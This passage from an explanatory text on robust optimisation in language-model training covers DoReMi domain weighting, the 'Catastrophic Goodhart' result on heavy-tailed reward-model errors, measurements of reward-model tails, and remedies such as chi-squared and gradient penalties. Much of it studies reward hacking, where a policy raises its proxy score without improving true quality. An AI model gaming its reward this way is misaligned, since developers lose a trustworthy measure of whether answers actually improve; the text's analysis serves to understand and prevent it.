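Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, draw an f-divergence ball around the losses of short spans within an answer, which gives more weight to the steps where the policy performs poorly. Compared with the same token-level training without the worst case, they report gains of 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500 and 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. *RiskPO* (2025) argues that risk-averse rewards also prevent the policy from becoming overconfident too early in training.

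### Weighting pretraining data

Before any preference training, a language model learns to predict text from a mixture of domains such as web pages, books and code. DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) chooses the proportions with group DRO. It trains a small model against the worst mixture of domains, records the domain weights, and uses them to set the mixture for training the large model. The ball contains only mixtures of these same domains.

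DoReMi compares domains by their excess loss, which is the small model's loss minus that of a reference model. Suppose the small model has a loss of 2.5 on legal text and 1.2 on code, and the reference model has losses of 2.45 and 1.0. Legal text has the higher raw loss, but code has the higher excess loss (0.2 versus 0.05) and so gets more weight, because the model still has more to learn there. Subtracting the reference loss also helps avoid putting too much weight on unpredictable text, which has a high loss under any model.

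In pretraining, a model usually sees each text only once, so a domain's loss varies with the texts that come next. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that this makes the domain weights oscillate strongly, and that settling on a stable mixture may require a large part of the corpus. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses similar instabilities when one model learns from several teachers. To limit the effect of outliers, it follows work that combines DRO with robust estimates of the mean, such as the median of several group averages.

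### When the ball contains policies

In RLHF, the distribution Q in the third section's inequality is the policy that training produces, rather than a worst case to guard against. If U is the reward model's score on answers drawn from the base model P, the KL risk of U at radius ε is the highest expected score that a policy can reach within a KL divergence of ε from P. By the theorem on subexponential tails, if the score's tail is heavier than exponential, the expected score can be made arbitrarily high at any positive radius.

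The reward model's score is only a proxy for what people want. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the reward model's error. They prove that if X makes U heavy-tailed while V has light tails, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence but almost no improvement in V. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

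The construction slightly raises the probability of very high scores. Suppose the score follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 3 and mean 1.5. Under the base model, a score above a million has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Raising this probability to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ produces a KL divergence of only about 0.0005 but adds about 24 to the expected score. If V is normally distributed, a divergence that small can raise its mean by at most about 0.03 standard deviations. The policy looks much better by its average score, but more than 99.99% of its answers have the same distribution as before.

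Light-tailed errors are safer, but only under a strong assumption. If the error X and the true quality V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the expected true quality of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This can fail if X and V are dependent. In one example, V is standard normal, and the reward model makes errors only when V is between −1 and 1. Those errors are normal with a larger variance than V, so very high scores come almost entirely from errors on middling answers. As one selects for ever higher scores, the average true quality doesn't grow without limit but tends to 1, because the best of the middling answers need the smallest errors to reach a given score. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly give this limit as 0.

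The theorem proves that bad policies exist inside the ball, but it doesn't prove that training will find them. A policy sampling its own answers will almost never produce one with probability 10⁻¹⁸, although training could approach such answers gradually. Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They expect the danger to be greatest when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust β to hit a target, because a policy can then raise its score by making its errors more extreme instead of improving its answers.

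### How heavy are the tails of reward models?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous, but its scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model also looked roughly normal. The Llama texts are the more relevant sample because the theorem concerns the tail of the reward distribution under the base model. (Kwa and colleagues use "subexponential" in its other sense, to mean heavy-tailed.)

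Random samples provide little information about the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log-probability was about −1,340. A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in expected score. A policy with the same divergence could instead draw all its answers from the top-scoring 1 in 630,000.

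This suggests that two reward models, both small by current standards, have light-tailed scores and so probably light-tailed errors, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also says that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt.

But RLHF goes wrong with these reward models too. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that when a policy is optimized against a learned reward model, its true quality eventually falls as it moves further from the base model. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the reward model's error and true quality are dependent, since the features that fool a reward model may be ones that people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

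### Chi-squared penalties on the policy

If heavy tails are the problem, a stricter divergence is a natural remedy. In the Pareto example, the change with a KL divergence of 0.0005 has a chi-squared divergence of about 250 million. Under a chi-squared limit, the expected score stays bounded if the score's variance is finite. Huang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to DPO in a method called χPO. According to Xu and colleagues, χPO uses chi-squared regularisation to avoid overfitting the estimated reward.

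The stricter chi-squared limit also restricts useful changes. A policy that gives only the best 1% of the base model's answers has a KL divergence of 4.6 from that model and a chi-squared divergence of 99. A chi-squared limit tight enough to rule out extreme errors may therefore also rule out most of the improvement. It also does not protect against light-tailed errors that depend on quality.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* tests a related penalty based on Rényi divergences. Because the available reward models have light tails, the paper artificially makes the training scores heavy-tailed and evaluates the policies with a second reward model. This setup isolates the effect of the divergence, but it can't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

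Another remedy is to clip the score, which bounds it, though Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping does harm when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, where a clipped reward would hide the largest gains and losses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients. It reports that when each method was tuned separately, the gradient penalty usually did best, and its advantage was clearest when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, it did slightly worse than a KL penalty whose base model was periodically replaced by the current policy.
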